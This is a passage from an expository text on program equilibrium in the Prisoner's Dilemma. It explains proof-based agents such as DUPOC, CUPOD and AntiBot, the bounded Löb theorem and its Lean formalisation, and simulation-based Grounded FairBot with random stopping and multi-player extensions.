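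WaitFairBot is a more troubling case because it is itself a cautious cooperator. There is one version for each number K. It cooperates if PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates with it and a second condition also holds. The second condition is true, but only PA+(K+1) or a stronger system can prove it. In the calculation by levels, this condition makes WaitFairBot defect against every opponent at levels 0 to K.

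Barasz and colleagues state without proof that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. The reason is clear from the levels. Up to level K, WaitFairBot makes the same moves as DefectBot. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot does so from some level onwards, and if K is at least that level, it also defects against WaitFairBot at level K. From level K+1, WaitFairBot cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every lower level from K upwards, so it never cooperates with this agent.

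With K = 2, for example, WaitFairBot and FairBot both defect and get 0. A FairBot that searched in PA+3 would reach mutual cooperation with this WaitFairBot, but not with a version that had a larger K. CooperateBot gets 2 against every version because it cooperates at all levels, but this also leaves it unprotected against defectors.

### Searches that never end

No one could run FairBot as defined, because against DefectBot it would search through longer and longer proofs without finding one and never return D. To deal with this, *modal combat* gives each player a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. LaVictoire and colleagues describe their agents as "computationally intractable" and similarly let them consult an oracle about what is provable.

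Without an oracle, a program can still list proofs one by one and return C if it finds the one it needs. If no such proof exists, the program searches forever and never returns D.

Because its search is unlimited, FairBot cooperates with every ordinary program that cooperates with it. If such a program halts and returns C when given FairBot's source code, the complete record of the run can be turned into a PA proof that it does. FairBot even responds correctly to the program that waits for an odd perfect number. If such a number exists, PA can verify it and FairBot cooperates, and if none exists, neither program ever returns C. The cooperators that FairBot wrongly refuses, such as the agent that cooperates if PA is consistent, all depend on the absence of a proof, which no finite run can confirm.

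To guarantee an answer, a programmer has to limit the search. Barasz and colleagues suggest a FairBot that checks all proofs up to some length N and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches, so two of these programs can still cooperate if N is large enough. However, the limited FairBot also defects against ordinary cooperators whose shortest proof of cooperation is longer than N.

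## DUPOC and CUPOD, which search for proofs up to a fixed length

DUPOC(k) is FairBot with a limit on its search. The name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and k is the program's proof budget, the greatest length of proof that it looks for. CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", has the same structure with the moves exchanged:

```
DUPOC(k)(opponent's source code):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that
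    "the opponent returns C when given DUPOC(k)'s source code": return C
    otherwise: return D

CUPOD(k)(opponent's source code):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that
    "the opponent returns D when given CUPOD(k)'s source code": return D
    otherwise: return C
```

Critch and colleagues measure proof length in characters rather than lines because a line can be any length. Only finitely many texts have at most k characters, and a computer can check whether each one is a valid proof, so DUPOC and CUPOD always halt.

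If the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. CUPOD never exploits anyone, because it returns D only after finding a proof that its opponent will defect too. But it protects its player less than DUPOC does, because it cooperates with any defector whose defection it can't prove.

### What the budget does

Critch and colleagues illustrate the effect of the length limit with two games against DefectBot. CUPOD(10) looks for a proof of at most 10 characters that DefectBot will defect. DefectBot will defect, but no proof of this is that short, so CUPOD(10) finds nothing and returns C. It gets −1 and DefectBot gets 3. CUPOD(10⁹) searches proofs of up to a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages. A hard-working student could write out a complete proof by hand within that limit, so CUPOD(10⁹) finds one and returns D, and both players get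 0.

DUPOC(10) can't prove anything about its opponent either, so it defects even against CooperateBot, though it would cooperate with CooperateBot if its budget were large enough. A very small budget therefore makes CUPOD behave exactly like CooperateBot and DUPOC like DefectBot.

### Two copies of the same program

When DUPOC(k) plays its own copy, both programs return C if k is large enough. Each returns C only if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that the other returns C. A mistaken argument predicts that both will defect. It assumes that a proof that the copy returns C must show that the copy finds a proof, which must show that the original finds a proof, and so on without end. Since no infinite proof fits within k characters, both searches would fail.

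This reasoning is wrong, but nearly everyone accepts it at first. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted that DUPOC would defect. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked gave the right answer for a valid reason, and that he got it wrong himself.

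When the limit on proof length is large, two DUPOCs cooperate with each other and two CUPODs defect against each other. Both results follow from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

### The bounded Löb theorem

By Löb's original theorem, a system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S. The theorem doesn't limit the length of the proofs, so we can't use it to determine whether DUPOC finds one within its budget. Critch proved a version that accounts for proof length, which we can use for this.

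Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be an increasing, computable function that eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log k. Suppose the system proves the following for all k above some number k₁:

*If p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.*

Then there is a number k₂ such that the system proves that p(k) is true for all k above k₂.

Critch and colleagues list four conditions on the proof system. It must be able to express every computable function and to write the number k in about log k characters, as decimal notation does. It must allow abbreviations within proofs. Finally, for any proof of ℓ characters, it must have another proof, at most a fixed constant times ℓ characters long, that the first is valid. Critch's original theorem also covers systems in which these second proofs are longer, but f must then grow faster.

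The proof of the theorem uses a helper statement, H(k), which refers to itself: "if H(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) is true". Here g is a function that grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. The system can carry out each of these steps:

1. Suppose H(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. The system can confirm this with another proof that is only a constant factor longer. Combining H(k) with the confirmation that its "if" part holds gives a proof of p(k). For large k, this combined proof has fewer than f(k) characters, so p(k) is true by the theorem's assumption.
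2. Step 1 has shown that if H(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) is true. This is what H(k) states, so the system has now proved H(k) for all large k at once, in a single proof of some fixed length.
3. To turn this into a proof of H(k) for one particular k, it is enough to add a few lines that write out k, which takes about log k characters. For large k, the result has fewer than g(k) characters.
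4. H(k) therefore has a proof of at most g(k) characters, and by step 1, p(k) is true.

To apply the theorem to DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) returns C when given its own source code", and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and returns C, which makes p(k) true. The system can prove this implication for every k because it follows from DUPOC's code. By the theorem, the system proves that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy for all k above some threshold. Since DUPOC is also unexploitable, two copies with large enough k form a program equilibrium in which each player gets 2.

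There is no infinite regress because the proof doesn't retrace the other program's search. One argument of fixed length covers all large budgets, and adapting it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. For k = 10⁹, writing out k takes 10 digits.

For CUPOD, let p(k) be "CUPOD(k) returns D when given its own source code". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, CUPOD(k) finds it and returns D, which makes p(k) true. So for large k, two CUPODs defect and get 0 each. DUPOC cooperates with its own copy, even though CUPOD seems friendlier because it never exploits anyone.

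Critch and colleagues retell a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a self-fulfilling belief. In the story, a cure works only if the patient believes in it, and Smullyan argues from Löb's theorem that the cure is therefore bound to work. For DUPOC, the self-fulfilling belief is that both programs will cooperate, and for CUPOD it is that both will defect.

The results extend to cases where the opponent's move is uncertain. Critch and colleagues define a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. With a large budget, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 90% if q is 95%.

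Critch also considers an objection from causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. If two DUPOCs run on separate computers and print their moves at the same time, what one prints can't affect what the other prints, so each seems to give up a point by printing C instead of D. But a program that printed D would have different source code, and DUPOC would have found no valid proof that it cooperates, so no program can get 3 points against DUPOC.

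Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen between institutions. They draft a "cooperative affidavit" for two organisations that have inspected each other's policies, culture and staff. Each organisation has a policy of cooperating once it concludes that the other will. The affidavit predicts that both will cooperate, and the prediction comes true because both can read it and see that it is sound. It isn't a contract and adds no penalties. Organisations that behave like CUPOD may instead cooperate until they understand each other, then start to defect. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings to adopt DUPOC-like policies first. This advice rests on an analogy, because the bounded Löb theorem doesn't apply directly to a company, whose staff may misread or ignore a policy.

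### Cooperation that the opponent can verify

Critch proved that two programs can cooperate even if their texts and proof-length limits differ. He lets a program's search extend beyond its limit k by an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's source code. A program is fair if it provably cooperates whenever there is a proof within this extended limit that its opponent cooperates with it. If the allowance grows fast enough, any two fair programs cooperate with each other once both their values of k are large enough. When checking proofs takes little computation, an allowance of seven times the square of the length of the opponent's text is sufficient. For an opponent of 1,000 characters, that is 7 million characters.

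A program called CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") uses a weaker test. It looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Critch and colleagues prove that with large budgets, CIMCICs cooperate with each other and with DUPOC. A few more lines turn a proof that both programs will cooperate into a proof of the conditional statement that CIMCIC looks for.

DUPOC doesn't cooperate with every program that would cooperate with it. It requires cooperation that Critch and colleagues call legible, meaning that the other program can verify it within its own resource limits. The program that counts to 10¹⁰⁰ before returning C cooperates legibly. But suppose a program starts with some number, scrambles its digits a trillion times, and returns C if the result is even. The result may well be even, but unless someone finds a shortcut, a proof has to include all trillion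 steps, which won't fit into a billion characters. DUPOC(10⁹) would then defect against a program that cooperates with it.

The other player gets −1, but would have got 2 by submitting a legible cooperator. Critch and colleagues say that DUPOC rewards legible cooperation but not "spaghetti code". They add that it also rewards programs that reward legible cooperation, since DUPOC cooperates with any fair program, given large enough budgets.

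### The cost of searching

Critch and colleagues' sample code tries every text of up to k characters, using Python's 100 printable characters. A programmer can easily set k to a billion, but no computer could finish the search. There are 10²⁰ texts of 10 characters and 10²⁰⁰ texts of 100 characters. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ texts per second would need 100 seconds for the 10-character texts and 10¹⁸² seconds for the 100-character texts.

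Critch and colleagues report that Oesterheld saw this exponential amount of computation as possibly prohibitive and argued that programs can cooperate more efficiently by simulating each other. They reply that the theorem does not depend on the order in which a program tries proofs. If two DUPOCs both start with the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, each finishes its search in a fraction of a second. They expect real programs to use the search heuristics of existing proof software such as Coq, and claim that verification can then be more efficient than simulation.

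The reply is convincing for two players who expect to meet programs like their own. It helps much less when no proof exists, because DUPOC must try every text up to its length limit before it returns D. DUPOC could avoid some of this work by also looking for a proof that its opponent defects and stopping when it finds one. That would shorten the search against DefectBot, but not against an opponent with no short proof that it cooperates or that it defects. A player could also put a proof of their program's cooperation in a source code comment for opponents to try first. Checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one, but the proof must still apply to the particular opponent.

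Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary home computer could run two DUPOCs until they cooperate, and they pose building such programs as an open problem. They also ask how much the two programs could differ before the search became too slow. Duclaux and colleagues call running the searches "computationally impractical" and instead prove which searches would succeed.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

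Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The programs' apparent symmetry isn't enough to prove that they make opposite moves, because exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof system. If the system represents C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a proof about cooperation may not have a counterpart about defection of the same length. One program might then find a proof within its length limit while the counterpart that the other program needs is slightly too long.

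Duclaux and colleagues remove this difficulty by choosing a proof system that treats the two moves alike. They start with Peano Arithmetic and add a symbol for each move, along with an axiom that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. They measure a proof's length by counting its symbols. Swapping the two move symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

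A proof refers to a program by a number that encodes its text. Exchanging the move symbols wouldn't change an ordinary numeral, so Duclaux and colleagues name each program by a number it shares with its mirror image, together with the two move symbols, whose order differs between the two programs. Exchanging the symbols then turns the name of DUPOC into the name of CUPOD.

DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD returns C when playing DUPOC. If we swap C with D and DUPOC with CUPOD, this becomes the statement that DUPOC returns D when playing CUPOD, which is what CUPOD tries to prove. The same swap turns any proof of one statement into an equally long proof of the other, so if both programs have the same length limit, either both searches succeed or both fail.

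If both searches succeeded, DUPOC would return C and CUPOD would return D. DUPOC would then have found a proof that CUPOD cooperates, which is false, and a system that proves only true statements cannot contain such a proof. So both searches fail, DUPOC returns D, and CUPOD returns C. DUPOC's player gets 3 and CUPOD's gets −1.

This outcome holds for every budget k, however small, as long as both programs have the same budget. But Duclaux and colleagues proved it only for their own proof system. Critch and colleagues allowed any system that meets their four conditions, and many such systems don't treat the moves alike.

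### A program that always defects

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake about DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection") in the earlier work. DIMCID looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues set the game between DIMCID and CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer, which seems right because CooperateBot never defects.

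The mistake arises because logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. So if DIMCID defects, the statement it looks for, "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", is true whatever the opponent does. A proof that DIMCID defects can therefore be extended by a few lines into a proof of that statement. Because DIMCID defects when it finds such a proof, "DIMCID defects" is another self-fulfilling statement, and by the bounded Löb theorem it is true for large budgets. Against CooperateBot, DIMCID defects and gets 3, while CooperateBot gets −1.

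The same argument works against any opponent, although the budget it requires may depend on the opponent. It also settles a question that Critch and colleagues left open about DUPOC and DIMCID. DIMCID defects once its budget is large enough, so DUPOC can't find a proof that DIMCID cooperates, and both players get 0.

### Checking the proofs by computer

Mistakes of this kind are easy to make and hard to spot, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language for proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The theory takes up about 159,000 lines and contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it over about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove.

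Because the kernel checks each proof, it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. Readers still have to check that the definitions have their intended meaning, for example that "length" means the number of symbols in a proof. Duclaux and colleagues reduced this task to checking ten definitions, which build on an existing Lean library for mathematical logic.

About 96,000 of the lines prove a bound on how long a proof the system needs to confirm another proof. Critch and colleagues had assumed that a proof of ℓ characters can be confirmed by one whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. This is enough for the bounded Löb theorem, because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length grows like a power of log k, and k eventually exceeds any power of log k.

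The budget k may have to be very large before two DUPOCs cooperate. If log₂ k symbols really took (log₂ k)¹⁶ symbols to check, the result would exceed k until k reached about 3 × 10³². The true number may be far lower, since the polynomial is only an upper limit. Duclaux and colleagues don't calculate how large the budget must be, and Critch and colleagues had left calculating such thresholds as an open problem. A programmer who wanted to submit DUPOC would therefore know that some budget is sufficient, but not how large it has to be.

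### When a failed search has no short proof

Many programs make their move because a search has failed. For example, DUPOC defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To predict such a move, an opponent has to prove that the search fails. That proof may need more than k symbols, even though the search covers only the finitely many texts of up to k symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot:

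```
AntiBot(k)(opponent's source code):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows that
    "AntiBot(k) returns D when given AntiBot(k)'s source code": return C
    otherwise: return D
```

If AntiBot plays a copy of itself and its search succeeds, it returns C, even though the proof it found shows that it returns D. A system that proves only true statements has no such proof, so the search fails and AntiBot returns D. The statement "AntiBot returns D when given AntiBot's source code" is therefore true, but it has no proof of at most k symbols.

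Any proof that AntiBot's search fails can be extended by a few lines into a proof that AntiBot returns D, because AntiBot's code shows that it returns D when the search fails. We have just seen that every proof that AntiBot returns D has more than k symbols. A proof that the search fails must therefore have more than k symbols minus the length of those few lines.

With no limit on proof length, the system can still prove that the search fails. One such proof goes through every text of at most k symbols and shows that none of them is the proof AntiBot is searching for. The number of these texts grows exponentially with k, and so does the length of the proof.

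AntiBot is the mirror image of ContrarianBot, with a limit on proof length added. Its statement about itself resembles Gödel's sentence, which is true but has no proof, except that AntiBot's statement does have proofs, all of them too long for AntiBot to find.

A successful search is much easier to certify than a failed one, because one can check the proof it found. This explains why two DUPOCs can cooperate even though each has to reason about the other's search. The proof they find shows that both searches succeed.

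### Meetings that remain undecided

The AntiBot argument shows that for some failed searches, no proof of the failure fits within the budget. Such a proof might exist for other failed searches, and because we don't know whether it does, the outcome of certain games is unknown.

Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent's source code is exactly that of CUPOD(k). It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. When it plays DUPOC(k), its search fails and it cooperates, because DUPOC's text differs from CUPOD's and no valid proof can show that they are the same.

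DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. Such a proof must show that CupodTrollBot's own search, which has the same limit k, fails. If a proof this short exists, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If not, DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1.

DUPOC needs a proof that CupodTrollBot's search will fail. The system can quickly prove that the two texts differ, so the statement CupodTrollBot tries to prove is false, but this doesn't show that the search will find no proof of it. If the system contained a contradiction, it could prove any statement, true or false, with a few more lines. A proof that the search fails would therefore also show that the system has no proof of a contradiction up to a length slightly below k symbols.

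A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, but for each n it can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, because there are only finitely many texts to check. Whether DUPOC can find its certificate therefore depends on how short these consistency proofs can be. If DUPOC succeeds for a large budget k, the system has a proof of about k symbols that it contains no proof of a contradiction with up to about k symbols.

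AntiBot helps explain why consistency proofs can't be extremely short. Suppose AntiBot's search had found a proof that AntiBot returns D. The system could check this proof and conclude that AntiBot returns C, a contradiction. Given the degree-16 bound on checking, that contradiction would have at most roughly k¹⁶ symbols. A proof that there are no contradictions up to this length could therefore be extended by a few lines to prove that AntiBot's search fails, which we know takes about k symbols or more. So a proof that there are no contradictions of up to n symbols must itself have at least about n¹ᐟ¹⁶ symbols.

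Duclaux and colleagues cite a general result of this form, due to Friedman in unpublished work from 1979 and to Pudlák in 1986. The shortest consistency proof for n symbols has at least n to the power of ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0. This lower bound does not rule out a proof of about n symbols, the length that matters for DUPOC. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, whether such a proof exists is an open question.

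Duclaux and colleagues' Lean library covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against its own copy. It contains proofs of the outcome for 69 pairings, and in the other nine the outcome depends on questions of this kind. When they need a definite outcome for these nine, they normally assume that no certificate fits, and they repeat the main analyses with the opposite assumption. One of the nine is the game between CUPOD and CIMCIC, another of Critch and colleagues' open problems. It can end in mutual cooperation, in mutual defection, or with CUPOD cooperating while CIMCIC defects.

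DUPOC's game against CUPOD avoids this uncertainty only because the symmetry between cooperation and defection forces the two searches to succeed or fail together. Without that symmetry, one would have to show that neither program can prove, within its budget, that the other's search fails.

The question matters most for PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with a limited budget exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that allows at most k symbols for each of PrudentBot's two proofs. If the opponent is DUPOC(k), PrudentBot must prove that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot, which requires proving that DUPOC(k)'s search for a proof of cooperation fails.

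The original PrudentBot could use the stronger system PA+1 for this test. The new version has only one proof system, and, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, one can increase only the budget. With large budgets, this PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copy if a certificate fits, and each player gets 2. If none fits, it defects against both, and each player gets 0.

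## Grounded FairBot, which runs its opponent and stops at random

Proof search works badly against an opponent whose code is hard to reason about. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, whose output may be impossible to prove anything about. Anyone with enough time can still run the network and see its output. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a post that writes its strategies in Python, calls simulation the more intuitive method because it is so hard to prove how an arbitrary program behaves. But two programs that each begin by running the other never finish, so at least one of them needs a way to stop.

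### Stopping after a fixed number of steps

The simplest fix is a step limit with a default move. Two identical copiers then both reach the limit, so they can't cooperate if the default is D. A default of C lets slow defectors exploit them.

Giving the copiers different limits helps only a little. Suppose copier A runs its opponent for up to a million steps and copier B for up to ten million. A reaches its limit first and returns its default move. B's limit is high enough for its simulation of A to finish, so B copies that move. Both programs therefore play A's default, and B's default has no effect.

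B can safely default to D, but then cooperation depends on A choosing C, which exposes A to slow defectors. A player who doesn't know the other's limit can't tell which role their program will have. If both players cautiously choose D, they get 0 whatever their limits are.

### Stopping at random

Oesterheld replaced the step limit with a random choice:

```
Grounded FairBot(opponent's source code):
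    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: run the opponent on Grounded FairBot's own source code
               and return the move it returns
```

Here ε is a small positive number, such as 0.05. The program makes a new random choice every time it runs, including when another program simulates it, so different layers of the simulation can behave differently on the same input.

When two Grounded FairBots meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each program in this chain has probability ε of returning C without running anything, so the chain ends with probability 1. The chain contains 1/ε programs on average. For ε = 0.05, that is 20 programs, including the original and 19 simulations, and about one chain in 170 has more than 100.

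The last program in the chain returns C, and each earlier program copies the move of the program it ran. Both players therefore always cooperate and get 2. The programs don't need the same text or the same ε. One of them can even be the plain copier, which has ε = 0, because the other will eventually stop the chain.

### What an opponent earns

Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p when it receives Grounded FairBot's source code. It receives the same text in the simulation and in the real game, so it can't behave well in one and badly in the other. Grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3, so the opponent's average payoff is

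3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + p(2 − 3ε).

For ε = 0.05, this is 0.15 + 1.85p:

| Opponent cooperates | Grounded FairBot cooperates | Opponent's average payoff | Grounded FairBot's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 1.815 | 1.795 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.075 | 0.975 |
| 0% | 5% | 0.15 | −0.05 |

If 2 − 3ε is positive, the opponent does best by always cooperating. Two Grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives the same bound. At exactly 2/3, the opponent gets 2 whatever it does. Above 2/3, Grounded FairBot cooperates by chance so often that the opponent gets more by defecting. With ε = 0.8, for example, DefectBot gets 2.4.

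Grounded FairBot is exploitable in Barasz and colleagues' sense, because it cooperates with DefectBot one time in 20 and loses 0.05 points on average. For programs that don't randomise, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both programs are unexploitable. When programs randomise, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if a defector gets no more than 2 points on average, and DefectBot gets only 0.15 against Grounded FairBot.

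Random stopping also produces an outcome when one player copies the other's move and the other does the opposite, a game that had no coherent outcome without it. Suppose the second player's program runs Grounded FairBot and returns the opposite of its move. With ε = 0.05, the chain of simulations still ends, and Grounded FairBot cooperates about 51% of the time, while its opponent cooperates about 49%.

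### A repeated game inside a single round

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. The innermost simulation cooperates, as tit-for-tat does in the first round of a repeated game, and each program outside it copies the previous move.

The payoffs also match those in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability 0.05, and so lasts 20 rounds on average. Tit-for-tat loses 1 point to a constant defector in the first round and nothing afterwards. That averages 0.05 per round, the same amount Grounded FairBot loses to DefectBot. The defector gains 3 points in the first round, or 0.15 per round.

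Oesterheld generalises this to other two-player games. A programmer chooses a first move and a rule for responding to the opponent's last move, and the resulting program inherits the properties of that strategy in the repeated game. But the program sees only the opponent's last move, so it can't follow strategies that need to remember more, such as grim trigger, which defects forever once the opponent has defected, or win-stay, lose-switch, which repeats or changes its own previous move depending on what the opponent did.

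### Choosing ε

A smaller ε reduces the loss to DefectBot but makes the chain longer. With ε = 0.001, the average loss is 0.001 points, and two Grounded FairBots need a chain of 1,000 programs on average to reach the same mutual cooperation.

In a podcast interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the host Daniel Filan calls this repetition wasteful and points out that a proof of cooperation between two FairBots doesn't get longer as ε shrinks. Oesterheld agrees and suggests that a compiler could analyse the two programs before running them. If it recognised that the chain will end in C and that every other program will copy this move, it could return C immediately. The compiler would only have to recognise a few patterns like this one, so it wouldn't need a general proof search.

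### What random stopping gives up

A simulation, unlike a proof, shows only what the opponent did in one run. That is enough if the opponent is deterministic, but an opponent that randomises draws new random numbers for the real game, and Grounded FairBot has no access to them. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, about 26% of games end with Grounded FairBot cooperating and the opponent defecting.

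Grounded FairBot may also never return a move. If its opponent is the program that waits for an odd perfect number, Grounded FairBot returns C at once with probability 0.05 and otherwise waits too. The proofs about Grounded FairBot assume this doesn't happen. Cooper and colleagues, for example, consider only replacement programs that halt with probability 1 against the others.

A player can avoid this problem by combining random stopping with a step limit and a default of D. Suppose each program in the chain uses 1,000 steps of its own, and the limit is a million steps. Two Grounded FairBots then reach the limit only if the chain exceeds about 1,000 programs, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³ when ε = 0.05. The default therefore almost never prevents them from cooperating, whereas it did prevent two copiers from cooperating. However, the program defects against cooperators that need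 more than a million steps.

### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

Like FairBot, Grounded FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot does defect against CooperateBot, because it checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot before cooperating. A programmer might try to do the same by simulation. The program would return C with probability ε. Otherwise it would run the opponent twice, once on the program's own text and once on DefectBot's, and cooperate only if the first run returned C and the second returned D.

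This works badly when the program plays against a copy of itself. The copy cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so each program in the chain has a small chance of wrongly classifying its opponent as too generous. If c is the probability that the program cooperates with its copy, then c = ε + (1 − ε)²c. This gives c = 1/(2 − ε), which is only 51% for ε = 0.05. The errors accumulate because when one program defects by mistake, every program outside it in the chain defects too.

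The program can reduce these errors by repeating the DefectBot test ten times and requiring D in most of the runs. The extra tests add little computation when the program plays its own copy, because DefectBot doesn't run any simulations and each test ends quickly.

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld also gives a reason for not exploiting CooperateBot. Suppose a player chooses a program at random from a list. The program at level 0 is CooperateBot, and each program after it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with the program one level below. An opponent that exploits CooperateBot gains 1 point if the player has chosen level 0, but loses 3 points if the player has chosen level 1. If each level is 0.95 times as likely as the one before, the opponent does best to cooperate with every program on the list, including CooperateBot.

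This argument holds only if the opponent might have chosen from such a list. Someone who submits CooperateBot may not have understood the game, as Oesterheld acknowledges, and in that case defecting against it has no hidden downside.

### Three or more players

With three players, the simulations multiply if each program simulates both of the others. On average, with ε = 0.05, a program starts 1.9 simulations, these start 3.61 in total, and the tenth layer contains more than 600.

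Let h be the probability that a program eventually returns a move. With probability ε it returns C at once. Otherwise it runs two simulations and returns a move only if both finish. So h = ε + (1 − ε)h², whose solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that if ε is below 1/2, the probability of finishing never exceeds the smaller solution, no matter how many layers are allowed. For ε = 0.05, each program returns a move only one time in 19, and all three do so about once in 7,000 games. An ε of at least 1/2 stops the growth, but the programs then ignore their opponents at least half the time.

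An opponent can cause the same growth in a two-player game by running Grounded FairBot twice before choosing a move. With ε = 0.05, Grounded FairBot again finishes only one time in 19.

In some games, a program can avoid the problem by simulating just one randomly chosen opponent. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1 point, including itself, and each defector keeps 2 points. If one player always defects and ε = 0.05, each of the others defects about 90% of the time. The defector gains 1 point by defecting but loses about 1.8 points because the others defect in response. Cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε up to 1/3.

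This works because a player can punish everybody at once by defecting, without finding out who defected first. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, player 1 can punish player 2 only by giving 3 of player 2's points to player 3, and can punish player 3 only by doing the reverse. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have started it or may have been punishing player 3. Player 1 could therefore easily reward the culprit, and they prove that no way of choosing whom to simulate solves the problem.

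### Making the simulations stop together

Cooper and colleagues let each program run all the others by making the simulations stop at the same point. Every program receives the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε, and this count, T, determines how many earlier rounds it simulates.

Suppose ε = 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The first three numbers are above 0.05 and the fourth is below it, so T = 3. The programs then work as follows:

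1. To simulate the first round, a program removes three numbers from the front of the sequence and runs every player's program, including its own, on what remains. The sequence now starts with 0.02, so these programs return their opening moves without simulating anything.
2. To simulate the second round, it removes two numbers. The sequence starts with 0.88, 0.02, so these programs simulate one earlier round and respond to it.
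3. To simulate the third round, it removes one number, and these programs simulate two earlier rounds.
4. The program now has a record of three rounds and uses it to choose its real move.

No simulation can go more than T layers deep. The simulated programs also can't detect that they are in a simulation, because they have access only to the number of rounds that came before them. They are in the same position as players in a repeated game who don't know which round will be the last.

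A program that followed these instructions literally would repeat the same runs many times. With three players and T = 19, each program would make about 275 billion runs, of which only 57 are different, three for each of the 19 earlier rounds. If the program stores each result and reuses it, the average running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided the rules for choosing moves are quick to apply.

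Since the programs see the full record, they can use strategies such as the grim trigger and identify the first player to defect. Cooper and colleagues prove that each player's average payoff is ε times the total that the corresponding strategy would get in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. They use this to prove a folk theorem. For any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their random choices, and that give each player more than its threat point, some set of these programs reaches those payoffs in equilibrium if ε is small enough. Tennenholtz's folk theorem relied on matching texts, whereas these programs respond only to what the other programs do when run.

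DiGiovanni and Clifton had used a related idea in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), where players also have private information they may choose to reveal. Their programs consult a shared device that detects the depth of a simulation and sends the same instruction, stop or continue, to every program at that depth. Cooper and colleagues don't need such a device because their programs control the depth themselves by shortening the sequence.

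The players still have to agree on a source of random numbers and on how to use it. Filan objects that there are many public sources of randomness and that it isn't obvious which one strangers would choose. Oesterheld accepts this as a drawback of the method. If players choose different values of ε, their programs still halt, but the comparison with a repeated game no longer holds exactly. If they use different random sequences, each program simulates a different history.

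A player could also use private random numbers to defect occasionally without the others predicting when. The programs therefore treat reading private random numbers as a visible action that they can punish. This may be too strict for a player with an innocent reason to be unpredictable. Oesterheld's example is choosing a password, which everyone else could work out if the player had to use the shared numbers.

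### Without shared random numbers

If the programs have only private random numbers, each can still pass its own sequence to the programs it simulates, so its simulations stop together. But different programs then simulate different histories. One may simulate a defection and prepare to punish it while another simulates everyone cooperating.

Cooper and colleagues show why this matters with a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate may also hire a lawyer, and if at least two do so, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does. If pirate 1 or pirate 2 defects, the other two can punish it only by both hiring lawyers at the same time, since otherwise the defector still gets 14.

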